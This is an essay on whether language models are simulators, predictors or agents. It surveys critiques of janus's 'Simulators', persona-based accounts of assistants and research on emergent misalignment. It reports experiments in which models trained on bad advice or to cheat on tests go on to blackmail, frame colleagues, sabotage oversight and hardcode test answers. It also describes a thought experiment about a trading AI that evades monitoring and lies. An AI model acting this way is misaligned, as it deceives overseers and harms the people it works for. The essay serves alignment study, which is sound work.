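GPT doesn't control what it is scored on during training. Janus contrasts it with a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network is scored on whatever images it produces. Janus describes one that drew anime characters and always posed them with their hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. Both GPT and the image generator learn to produce realistic output, but only the image generator could improve its score by avoiding difficult subjects.

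By the same argument, training gives GPT no direct incentive to control its prompt or to keep a scene going. People choose the prompt and decide when to stop. A character may plead with them to continue, but the model could just as well write that the character dies in the next sentence.

Janus adds two qualifications in the notes to the essay. First, training optimizes slightly beyond the next word. The model reuses parts of its earlier calculations when it predicts later words, so training shapes those calculations partly by how much they help with the later predictions. Second, predicting well may require planning. Predicting a grandmaster's move could involve looking several moves ahead, even if training doesn't reward the model for the game's outcome.

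The argument also assumes that the model acquired the objective it was trained on, which alignment writers call inner alignment. Log loss measures only how good the predictions are, so a model that had developed a different goal might score just as well by predicting text accurately, perhaps to keep its developers from changing it. Janus acknowledges that if inner alignment fails, properties like prediction orthogonality may fail too.

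*How are simulators and agents related* describes one way this could happen. A part of the model that reasons about consequences might help it predict well, and that part could come to have preferences of its own. The post doesn't offer evidence that this has happened in any real model. But because it could happen, janus's argument removes only one important reason to expect a base model to seek power. To rule out the others, researchers would need evidence about what the model has learned. Critics of the essay also question whether anything like a simulation takes place inside these models.

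### The prompt as the start of a process

The user of a base model specifies the process to simulate in the prompt. They consider what kind of text would contain a good answer, write the beginning of that text, and let the model continue it.

OpenAI used a simple form of this when it tested GPT-3, putting several questions with correct answers before the one it wanted answered, since a list of correct answers is likely to continue with another. Users found other methods. Alexander retells a story from *Simulators* in which someone asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then asked how an extremely intelligent AI would answer it and got a good one. Alexander thinks GPT was completing a text about the question the first time and a text about a clever AI the second.

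That is only an anecdote, but other people have measured large effects. Janus cites one test in which a prompt written as Python code raised GPT-3's accuracy at sorting lists by 400%, and another in which changing the order of the examples raised accuracy by up to 30%. A low score can therefore come from a bad prompt as well as a weak model. Since nobody can try every prompt, janus argues that no such test can reliably show the most GPT can do.

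The order in which a text develops also matters. Suppose a shop buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sends back 39 pencils, and the user asks how many are left. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the model has to produce the number immediately, with only a limited amount of calculation for each fragment of text. If the prompt ends with "First we work out how many pencils were in the boxes", a likely continuation is that 17 × 24 is 408. The next step then only has to subtract 39 from the 408 already in the text to get 369. Each of these predictions is easier than predicting the answer immediately.

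Asking for the answer first can do more harm than losing this help. If the model wrongly guesses 379 and then continues with "because", a realistic continuation is a bad argument for 379, since people who have just stated an answer usually go on to defend it. Janus warns that a premature answer can turn all the reasoning after it into rationalisation. Developers have since used post-training to make many models reason before they answer, so users now have to set this up themselves less often.

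Janus applies the same point to a suggestion to ask a future GPT to predict a solution to the alignment problem from 2,000 years in the future. A perfect predictor might give a useful reply, but a model with limited power would have to state the solution before it had generated any of the work needed to find it. This is because a finished article usually presents its solution in a very different order from the one in which people found it, and leaves out most of the failed attempts. The model would probably do better with the opening of a research notebook, in which someone lists what is known, tries an idea and checks whether it works, though a realistic notebook about a very hard problem may well end without a solution.

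## Does "simulator" describe how language models work?

Calling a language model a simulator can mean two things. The first is that a story or conversation unfolds much as a simulated solar system does, with a program adding one fragment of text at a time according to rules the model has learned. The second is that the network chooses each fragment by internally simulating whatever produced its training text, such as a person deciding what to write. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

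A traditional weather forecasting program divides the atmosphere into many small cells and calculates how the air in them behaves. DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from past records how the weather tends to change over a few hours, and it makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. Both programs can simulate a week of weather, but only the traditional one calculates the physics. Janus made a similar distinction in *Simulators*, writing that records of what people do might be enough to create convincing virtual humans without copying a brain.

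### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a model trained on human writing can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take far more ability than producing it.

One of his examples uses a hash function, which converts any text into a string of characters. The conversion is quick to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose someone makes up a random password of 20 lower-case letters and posts its hash followed by the password, which takes her a moment. A model that processes text from left to right gets the hash first, so to predict the password it has to find the right one among $26^{20}$, or about $2\times10^{28}$, possibilities.

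Another example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. If an entry begins with 8,633, the next number is 89, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. A model that can't factorise and guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes has a log loss of $\ln 21$, or about 3.04, on that number. A model that can factorise has a loss close to zero. So training rewards the model for learning to factorise, although whoever wrote the list only had to multiply.

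Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage this for large primes, but he argues that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. This also applies to far more ordinary text. To predict the results in a scientist's paper, the model has to work out what probably happened in the laboratory, which the scientist only had to record. When it predicts rap battle lyrics that someone may have spent an hour writing, it gets only a fixed number of calculation steps for each fragment.

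People make mistakes without trying, but predicting them also takes skill, because an observer has to know someone well to say which mistake she will make next. Yudkowsky compares such an observer to an actress who plays a careless character convincingly without being careless herself.

Readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that prediction has no human-level ceiling, but some objected to his argument for it. Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human. One critic replied in the comments that being human has no human-level ceiling either, since a more intelligent person could do better at almost everything people try to do. Others defended Yudkowsky by reading the sentence more narrowly, as saying that GPT's training includes problems no human can solve. That narrower claim seems right, and it is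 enough to support his conclusion.

The argument doesn't establish his title, though, because it is about what GPTs are trained to do, and the title is about what they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this training to predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, and builds a model of the world because that helps it predict. So "predictor" can accurately describe how something learned and still leave out most of what it learned. A network trained to predict text might do it by simulating people, recalling facts, doing arithmetic, or a mixture of these.

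The hash example counts against a strong version of the claim about the network. Even a model that could simulate anyone perfectly would have to work out from the hash which password this person had chosen. Yudkowsky thinks that identifying exactly who is speaking, and what is on their mind, is often harder than producing their next word. If he is right, a very good predictor must do more than simulate.

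### What the essay claims

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, used these examples to argue against janus in a review of *Simulators*. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* said that nobody seemed to disagree with the essay, and a commenter corrected this by citing Habryka's verdict that "the core thesis is wrong".

Habryka takes a simulator to be something that learns how a system changes from one moment to the next, then applies that rule repeatedly until it reaches the moment to be predicted. A model that simulated the whole Earth, including everyone writing its training text, could predict that text perfectly, but this would take far more computing power than any model has. Habryka expects real models to do some simulating and a lot of ordinary problem-solving. He points out that human actors also do much more than simulate a character. They think about the story's period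 and notice which scenes will be difficult. They may also solve a problem using their own knowledge, then work out how the character could have solved it.

He was especially worried about conclusions readers had drawn from the essay. Some had ruled out the possibility that base models have situational awareness, meaning any grasp of what the model is and how people are using it. Others had predicted that language models could never outperform people at certain tasks because they only simulate human thinking, but models had since outperformed people at some of those tasks. Still others thought developers could safely make these models as large as they liked, since a larger model would just be a more faithful simulation of whatever produced its training text.

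Habryka thought the essay itself made these predictions, though he wasn't sure. The prediction about human limits doesn't seem to be there, because janus says the model's own power limits the skill of the agents it can simulate. Janus doesn't promise that larger models are safe either, and warns that the essay's conclusions may fail if training gives a model some other goal. But comparing a model to the laws of physics makes it easy to forget that warning, because laws of physics have no goals.

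Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. He agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and he allowed that janus might have picked a better word. He valued the essay for identifying a surprising development, which was that the systems people were starting to treat as early general AI fitted none of the types in Bostrom's book.

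Another commenter went through several statements in the style of the essay and gave each a correct reading and a mistaken one. The correct readings are about the text, and the mistaken ones are about the network:

| Statement | Correct reading | Mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT is a simulator | Text develops step by step according to rules that GPT has learned | GPT keeps a model of the physical Earth and moves it forward to find the next word |
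| GPT can simulate many people | Different openings lead to long texts that read like different people | GPT contains a conscious simulated person whose thoughts it turns into words |
| Characters know facts, but GPT doesn't | How easily GPT states a fact depends on the text so far | GPT keeps track of what each person in its simulated world knows |

Habryka thought the correct readings were too weak to predict anything, because almost any program that works in steps would count as a simulator. Even AlphaZero would count, since it plays games forward move by move to decide what to do. The commenter answered that if you give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by former world champion Magnus Carlsen, it will play whatever move it rates highest rather than continue like Carlsen. But a base model's continuation depends on who seems to have produced the text so far, and people can test this.

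In another reply, a commenter used the idea to suggest a method for predicting what a base model will do. The method is to work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, then predict what that process would write next. The commenter admitted that this fails if the process can do things the model can't, such as factorise very large numbers, but called it a good first approximation.

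Habryka objected that this only restates the training task. He also pointed out that language models know more than any human, so no human author could have written everything they write. The commenter replied that the recipe was only for base models, which do struggle to combine kinds of knowledge that rarely occur in one person. For example, a user who wants a well-reasoned rap about the benefits of blood donation often has to write an opening that makes such an unusual author seem likely. Habryka then accepted that this commenter had drawn none of the conclusions he was criticising.

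By this stage they disagreed about much less than the review's verdict suggests. Janus later described the essay as mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and thought that people who found it controversial had usually misread it. If so, the misreading is partly due to the word "simulator", which makes it easy to imagine a simulation running inside the network. One commenter suggested saying that GPT "currently produces simulations". This seems better to me than "GPT is a simulator", because it describes what people can observe and doesn't imply that the model will always behave this way.

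### Does training look only one word ahead?

Habryka thought that much of the behaviour of base models came from training being myopic, meaning that it concerns only the next fragment of text. Another commenter replied that training also prepares a model for its later predictions, a point janus had made in the notes to the essay.

It does so through attention, the mechanism by which a model reuses its earlier calculations. Write $h_s$ for the model's calculations at position $s$, $\ell_s$ for its loss on the fragment that comes right after, and $\mathcal{L}$ for its total loss on the text. Training adjusts the calculations according to

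$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_s}=\frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial h_s}+\sum_{t>s}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s}.$$

The first term measures how the calculations affect the next prediction, and the sum measures how they affect all the later ones. If training were completely myopic, the sum would be missing. Suppose a detective story mentions a locked window on its first page. Registering that detail may not help the model predict the next word, but it may help a great deal 500 words later, when the inspector explains how the thief got in. Training therefore favours registering it straight away.

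Researchers have demonstrated this kind of preparation with artificial data that requires it, but it is less clear how much ordinary text requires it. Either way, janus's argument about steering still holds, because during training a model can prepare for later text but can't change it.

The dispute matters more for the claim about the network. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, Habryka and dxu discuss whether a model could plan within one forward pass, the run through its layers that produces the probabilities for one fragment. A model that writes out its reasoning can search for an answer over hundreds of fragments, but a search inside one pass is harder to picture.

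In one pass, AlphaZero's network rates only the next move, but it is trained to match the results of a search through many continuations. The dialogue suggests that its internal calculations therefore look beyond the next move. This is plausible, but the network could also have learned shortcuts. As dxu points out, simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly without search. So a network can reproduce the result of someone's planning without repeating it, and we can't tell from good predictions alone whether it planned.

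Habryka and dxu also describe a useful way for a model to use its own writing that prediction wouldn't teach. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a very long problem it would help to restate the question now and then to keep it in view. People need such reminders less and write few of them, so a model that imitates people will rarely write any. Habryka and dxu both think a little reinforcement learning could fix this, and Habryka suggests a few hundred to a thousand examples.

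### Testing base models as simulated people

If generated text unfolds like human text, a base model should be good at standing in for a person in a conversation. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* with seven pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained further to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

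The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chats between people and AI systems, and two of people working on a task together. Kang and colleagues took 4,185 points at which a person was about to speak and had each model write eight versions of what came next. They gave every model the conversation so far, and also told the instruction-trained models to continue as the user.

One of their measures was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average log loss. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely options. They compared each model's perplexity on what people said with its perplexity on its own output. A model that has learned how people talk should have about the same perplexity on both.

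The chess position in which grandmasters choose the flawed move 60% of the time shows how this works:

| System | Perplexity on grandmasters' moves | Perplexity on its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the grandmasters (60–40) | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Guesses evenly (50–50) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Bets on the flawed move (99–1) | 6.3 | 1.06 |

Kang and colleagues found that the base models had nearly equal perplexity on their own output and on human text. The instruction-trained models resembled the system that bets on one move, with low perplexity on their own output and much higher perplexity on human text. The base models also predicted people's words more accurately and preserved more of the variety in how people talk.

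Equal perplexities aren't enough to show that a model is a good simulator, because the system that guesses evenly also has them despite having learned nothing about grandmasters. The accuracy results therefore matter too. The two kinds of model also received different prompts, which could account for some of the gap between them.

The base models were also imperfect stand-ins for people, as they sometimes wrote things that didn't belong in the conversation and could lose track of what the simulated person wanted over long stretches. The best results came from having a base model write several candidate replies and an instruction-trained model choose one without changing it. So the study supports the claim about the text, most clearly for a single turn of conversation.

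Kang and colleagues adopt the view that a base model internally represents the state of the person speaking, but perplexity leaves this claim open because it measures only the probabilities the network outputs. Two networks could give the same probabilities and reach them in different ways. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the calculations themselves. For example, they might look for a representation of the speaker's beliefs and check whether altering it changes the text as a change of belief would.

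### Simulation as role play

Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of people. If $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the next thing someone says, and $z$ the speaker's hidden state, including their personality, beliefs and aims, then

$$p(u\mid c)=\int p(u\mid c,z)\,p(z\mid c)\,dz.$$

The formula averages over everyone who might be speaking, giving more weight to those who fit the conversation better. A short description such as "a retired teacher from Leeds" fits many people, so two runs can produce teachers with opposite opinions. Kang and colleagues say this isn't an error, because the description never specified one person. To keep the character consistent, the user has to add each new trait to the text as it appears.

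Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds restate janus's ideas more cautiously in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a part, which lets people use ordinary words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without assuming that the network has beliefs or wants of its own.

One of their examples is the game of Twenty Questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start, and her answers depend on that choice. A language model can say that it has thought of an object and answer every question consistently without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers. Each version reads like a real game, even though no object chosen at the start guided the model's answers.

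"Role play" makes this easier to accept than "simulator" does, since nobody expects an actor to have the character's memories. But it also suggests that there is an actor, and janus chose "simulator" to avoid suggesting that. Habryka might not see this as a fault, because he expects a model to do a lot of thinking that doesn't belong to any character.

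## What type is a language model after reinforcement learning?

Janus's reasons for thinking that GPT has no goals are about base models, which few people use. The assistants that answer questions and write software have also gone through post-training, so those reasons don't automatically apply to them.

### From matching text to earning reward

In the first stage of post-training, the model trains on examples of good replies. It is still learning to match text, but from a much narrower collection.

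Reinforcement learning changes the training target to the score of a complete reply, and makes the whole sequence of words that led to a high score more likely. Training a base model doesn't reward steering a story, because the next words always come from the original text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes them itself. Suppose raters like happy endings. Introducing a charming neighbour on page one isn't scored at the time, but it makes a wedding on the last page more likely, so training can reinforce it too.

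Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original probability of a reply $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the penalty uses the standard measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the policy with the best total score is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

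Take the chess position in which grandmasters find the winning move 40% of the time, and give a reward of 1 for that move and 0 for the flawed one:

| Strength of the penalty | Chance of the winning move |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 99% |

The model in the first row imitates grandmasters, and the one in the last row plays to win, or at least makes the same moves as a system that does. The formula has no threshold at which one type becomes the other.

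The formula also suggests that light reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the base model already does fairly often, while heavy reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Suppose a brilliant move has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, and only that move earns a reward. With a penalty strength of 0.2, its chance rises to only about one in 6,700. Lowering the penalty strength to 0.05 raises the chance to 99.8%, although the model would first have to make the move by chance during training.

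Companies then put many of these models in the kind of loop that Willison describes, in which a program runs the model's commands and adds the results to the text. A base model can write a convincing record of such a session, but it will make up the results as well as the commands. In the loop, a computer actually runs the commands, so the model can respond to real errors. Developers can also train on whole sessions, each perhaps 50 commands long, and give a reward only if the job is finished at the end. Training then reinforces commands for what they led to, and these can include commands that look things up, check work and get around obstacles.

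The loop also matters for Kenton and colleagues' test of agency. AlphaGo's network seems to fail that test because it can't adapt to new rules without being retrained. If a travel site has mixed up its buttons, so that "Confirm" cancels the booking, a language model in a loop can read the cancellation notice and try the other button without retraining. But a good simulation of a competent travel clerk would do the same, so this behaviour doesn't show whether the model is pursuing a goal or portraying someone who is.

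### The stock trader

*Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 post written at the AI Safety Camp research programme, considers what follows from each possibility. An agent-first system has its own goals and, to serve those goals, simulates people to predict how they will react. A simulator-first system portrays a character, and any goals belong to that character. A blended system mixes goal pursuit and simulation.

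The post's example is an AI that trades stocks for a company. The company wants it to make money without breaking the law, and insider trading would be an easy way to make more.

An agent-first trader looks for the best way to satisfy whatever goals its training gave it. The company can penalise it for breaking the law only when it detects the offence, so the trader can do well by avoiding detection. Penalising evasion has the same problem, because the company must detect that too. Whether the trader stays honest depends on whether honesty is easier than concealment, which in turn depends on how good the monitoring is and how capable the trader is.

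A simulator-first trader does what its character would do in that job. Most people keep to the rules most of the time, so a well-chosen character would usually turn down an insider's tip. But people give in under enough pressure. If the company fills the trader's instructions with threats about missing targets, the character could start to cheat and lie about it. The post makes no firm prediction about a blended trader.

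These descriptions suggest a test, though the post doesn't run one. Researchers could vary the chance of getting caught and the pressure on the trader one at a time. An agent-first trader should respond mainly to the chance of getting caught, and a simulator-first one mainly to what the situation suggests about its character. The results would be hard to interpret, because many human traders also respond to the chance of getting caught.

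The post concludes that agents have a high potential for misalignment and simulators a mild to moderate one. With tools, the danger comes from the people who use them, who may be criminals or well-meaning users who make mistakes. It rates agents as worst because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People care about more things than anyone can write down, and a powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out. A simulator first learns a broad, approximate picture of human values from its training text, and the characters it simulates form their goals within that picture. The post suggests that this order of learning may make simulators safer, but warns that adding reinforcement learning could erode the advantage.

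A commenter objected that humans aren't aligned either. People understand human values fairly well, but they have their own goals and don't automatically want what their employer wants. A simulated human would have the same problem. The reply conceded that "alignment" had drifted in the post towards meaning an understanding of human values, and said the ranking was only about the dangers of unlimited optimisation towards alien goals.

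This makes the ranking more defensible but much less reassuring. A company can also run many copies of the same trader. If the pressure makes each copy cheat on 1% of working days, 1,000 copies will cheat about ten times a day. That could be a serious problem even if none of them has an alien goal.

### The assistant as a character

On one view, a post-trained model is still a simulator, and post-training picks the character it simulates. In a 2023 passage that the RLHF Book quotes, Scott Alexander wrote that if developers punish a simulator for simulating bad characters, it starts simulating good ones, until it simulates only the helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

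The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued in *the void* that developers had left this character badly underspecified, and that models filled the gaps partly with whatever people say about language models. A commenter compared the model to someone co-writing a story about an alien called a "xyzzy". The co-writer knows about the alien's planet and how its species evolved, but nobody has said what it thinks of video games or why it is talking to humans, so the co-writer has to make something up and build on it.

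Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop a similar account in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the research blog of Anthropic, which makes Claude. A persona is a character that the model has learned to simulate, and "the Assistant" is the one that replies to users. They hold that post-training refines the model's picture of the Assistant's personality and goals, among other traits, and that this picture largely determines how the product behaves. To predict the effect of training on a reply to a user's message, they ask what sort of character would give that reply, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

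Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from models describing themselves as human. When a Claude model ran a vending machine business, it wrote that it would deliver an order in person and that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Its training probably never rewarded such statements, but a simulated shopkeeper would naturally write them. Marks and colleagues also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the standard goal in stories about AI takeover.

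The paperclip example is weaker than it looks, because the researchers supplied the premise that there was a secret goal and the model only had to fill in what the goal was. More generally, these cases are good evidence that training text shapes how an assistant talks, but weaker evidence about what directs a long series of actions.

The model also keeps much of its old behaviour outside conversations. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. A system that always aimed to help users would presumably have written the poem.

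Commenters on *the void* disagreed about how much the original training text still matters after post-training. One of them, evhub, imagined a model with only a good persona and a bad one. Training text about dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. Post-training on just 20 examples, each twice as likely to come from the good persona as from the bad one, would then shift the odds by a factor of about a million.

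Another commenter replied that many different characters could behave well during training, including some deceptive ones. If a deceptive character gives exactly the same replies as the good one, every example fits both equally well, and 20 examples leave the odds between them unchanged. The character the model ends up with could then depend on the text it learned from earlier. A third commenter doubted that training resembles this kind of calculation closely enough for either argument to be reliable.

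### Could the model have goals of its own?

The persona account is reassuring only if no goals besides the Assistant's matter. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether that is so, and they describe a range of views.

The "shoggoth" view, at one end, compares the model to an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own goals, plays the Assistant only because that serves them, and could stop. The "operating system" view, at the other end, holds that the model runs the Assistant but has no goals, much as the laws of physics have none.

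The "router" view is in between. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know. Users would then be deceived even though neither character lied, and a researcher who studied only the characters' motives would miss the deception.

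Reinforcement learning can produce agency without a persona. Marks and colleagues point to networks that became superhuman at chess and Go without human games to imitate. They still expect most of the agency in language models to come from personas, because a base model can already simulate people pursuing various goals, and adapting that ability is easier than building a new one. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands.

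This argument is strongest when post-training adds little, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more opportunities for agency without a persona. But they say their account didn't seem to become less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

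A commenter on the forum version of *the persona selection model* raised a further possibility, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*. Once developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for the original training, reinforcement learning might distort the Assistant rather than replace it with a different character. Researchers could then still recognise the Assistant in conversation but be wrong about what it would do in a long task.

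A commenter on *the void* objected with the example of a model that reinforcement learning has pushed to end its stories with a wedding party. A base model has to keep working out where a story is going, while the trained model can assume the wedding and prepare for it early. The base model has already learned 99% of what this requires, such as how stories reach weddings, and reinforcement learning only has to make the model more confident about the ending. If that is right, the evidence that post-trained models reuse what they learned as base models does little to rule out agent-first systems, because a small change could direct the old abilities toward a new goal.

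The same commenter blamed reinforcement learning for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Someone replied by citing studies that found sycophancy in models before reinforcement learning and little increase afterwards. On one measure, 1,000 steps of training changed the result by less than 5%. The commenter looked at the studies and accepted that most base models are sycophantic, but noted that OpenAI's weren't on that measure, and that another measure had risen from 20% to 30%. Someone else added that OpenAI had more or less confirmed that reinforcement learning caused an episode of extreme sycophancy in one of its products. So reinforcement learning doesn't seem to create sycophancy, but it can make it a lot worse.

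Marks and colleagues also report an experiment that counts against the strict operating system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip. Heads meant the model would answer an easy question about dice, and tails meant it would write a program to help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 combinations of tasks, it tended to favour the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result about a 50% chance.

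A neutral simulator should predict heads and tails with equal probability, whatever the user wishes. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have affected text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but both make it unsafe to assume that the Assistant's preferences affect only the Assistant's own words.

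### Bad advice and bad characters

The best evidence for the persona account comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious replies to ordinary questions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad advice. For each subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, the OpenAI researchers generated 6,000 questions and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. They then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions like robbing a bank. Training on correct answers had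 no such effect.

The persona account explains this as a change in what the model treats as likely about the Assistant. Suppose the model initially gives a 95% chance that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning, and a 5% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that a well-meaning programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of replies, and a malicious one in 50%. After a single insecure reply, Bayes' rule raises the chance of malice from 5% to about 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters would probably have written it, and the chance would stay near 5%. Marks and colleagues report that asking for the insecure code during training does prevent the broad misalignment.

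Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features that ideally correspond to things people can recognise. They compared the model before and after training and picked 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become more active. They then strengthened or weakened each one and found ten that strongly affected misalignment.

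They called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned replies, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad answers. This is much stronger evidence than self-description, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change.

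These models were also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. So little training on an unrelated subject could plausibly restore a familiar character, but it would be surprising if it could remove a new set of goals.

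Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning. They rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. Some of its written reasoning mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona. A reward score carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training activated something the model had already learned. The result weakens any simple rule that training on examples produces characters while reinforcement learning produces goals.

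Later work casts doubt on the idea that training on text about villains is enough to make a model misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on instructions and replies based on the same content did. The persona account has a natural explanation for this, since a wicked reply from the Assistant is evidence about the Assistant's own character, which a story about a villain is not. But the two kinds of text also differ in other ways, and one of those might be the cause.

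*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training that causes emergent misalignment can damage the simulator as well as change the character it plays. The researchers had models role-play a variety of people and fill in questionnaires. They also found that the internal representations of a model trained on insecure code varied in fewer ways than those of the original model or one trained on secure code. If so, the model has become a worse simulator, because it can no longer keep its characters distinct, without becoming a better agent.

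### Models that learn to cheat

In these experiments, researchers deliberately rewarded bad answers. Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, can happen without researchers intending it. People would expect reward hacking from an agent-first system, so it is harder for the persona account to explain.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) built on an earlier experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research. Jose and Stastny used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and the instructions hinted at these tricks. By the end of training, in the runs where the model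 learned to cheat, it did so almost 100% of the time.

The models then faced unrelated tests in which they could misbehave. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the company would expand its AI trading programme. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

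In another set of runs, Jose and Stastny used a technique called inoculation prompting. They added a line to the instructions saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that hadn't.

The added line should have made little difference if reward alone determined what a model became, because both groups were rewarded for the same tricks. The persona account predicts the difference, since cheating with permission is much weaker evidence about a character than cheating without it. But both groups learned to exploit the tests, which the agent-first account also predicts. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

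Training can also tie cheating closely to a particular prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes arithmetic problems in which a model can either write a valid expression or tamper with the program that checks it. Two small models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the prompt after training, the cheating almost disappeared. These models apparently hadn't learned a general goal of passing tests by any means, but they were far smaller than the models companies sell as agents.

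Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder results. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active. This looks like a partial change of character, or perhaps the start of a more strategic system.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's beliefs about cheating before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama on roughly 56,000 documents, written by other models, that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The persona account gives some reason to expect this to work. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on written statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, even though its training data contained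 no examples of Pangolin doing so.

At first, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, kept that view when challenged in debates, and was more approving of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than the models that had not been given the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, while theirs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five.

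In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did work, and models that learned to cheat later expressed those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, like the link between cheating and bad character. So a model can describe cheating as harmless while still connecting it with malice in a way that affects later training. The blackmail test gave an earlier warning than the interviews, because the model trained on the documents was doing worse on it even before learning to cheat.

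## Which safety plans rely on a system staying one type?

Some AI safety plans work only if a system stays the type its designers intended. Three such plans use predictive systems. One asks a predictor for new research, another uses a predictor to check what agents do, and a third changes what a simulator learns about AI so that it will portray a better assistant.

### Asking a predictor for new research

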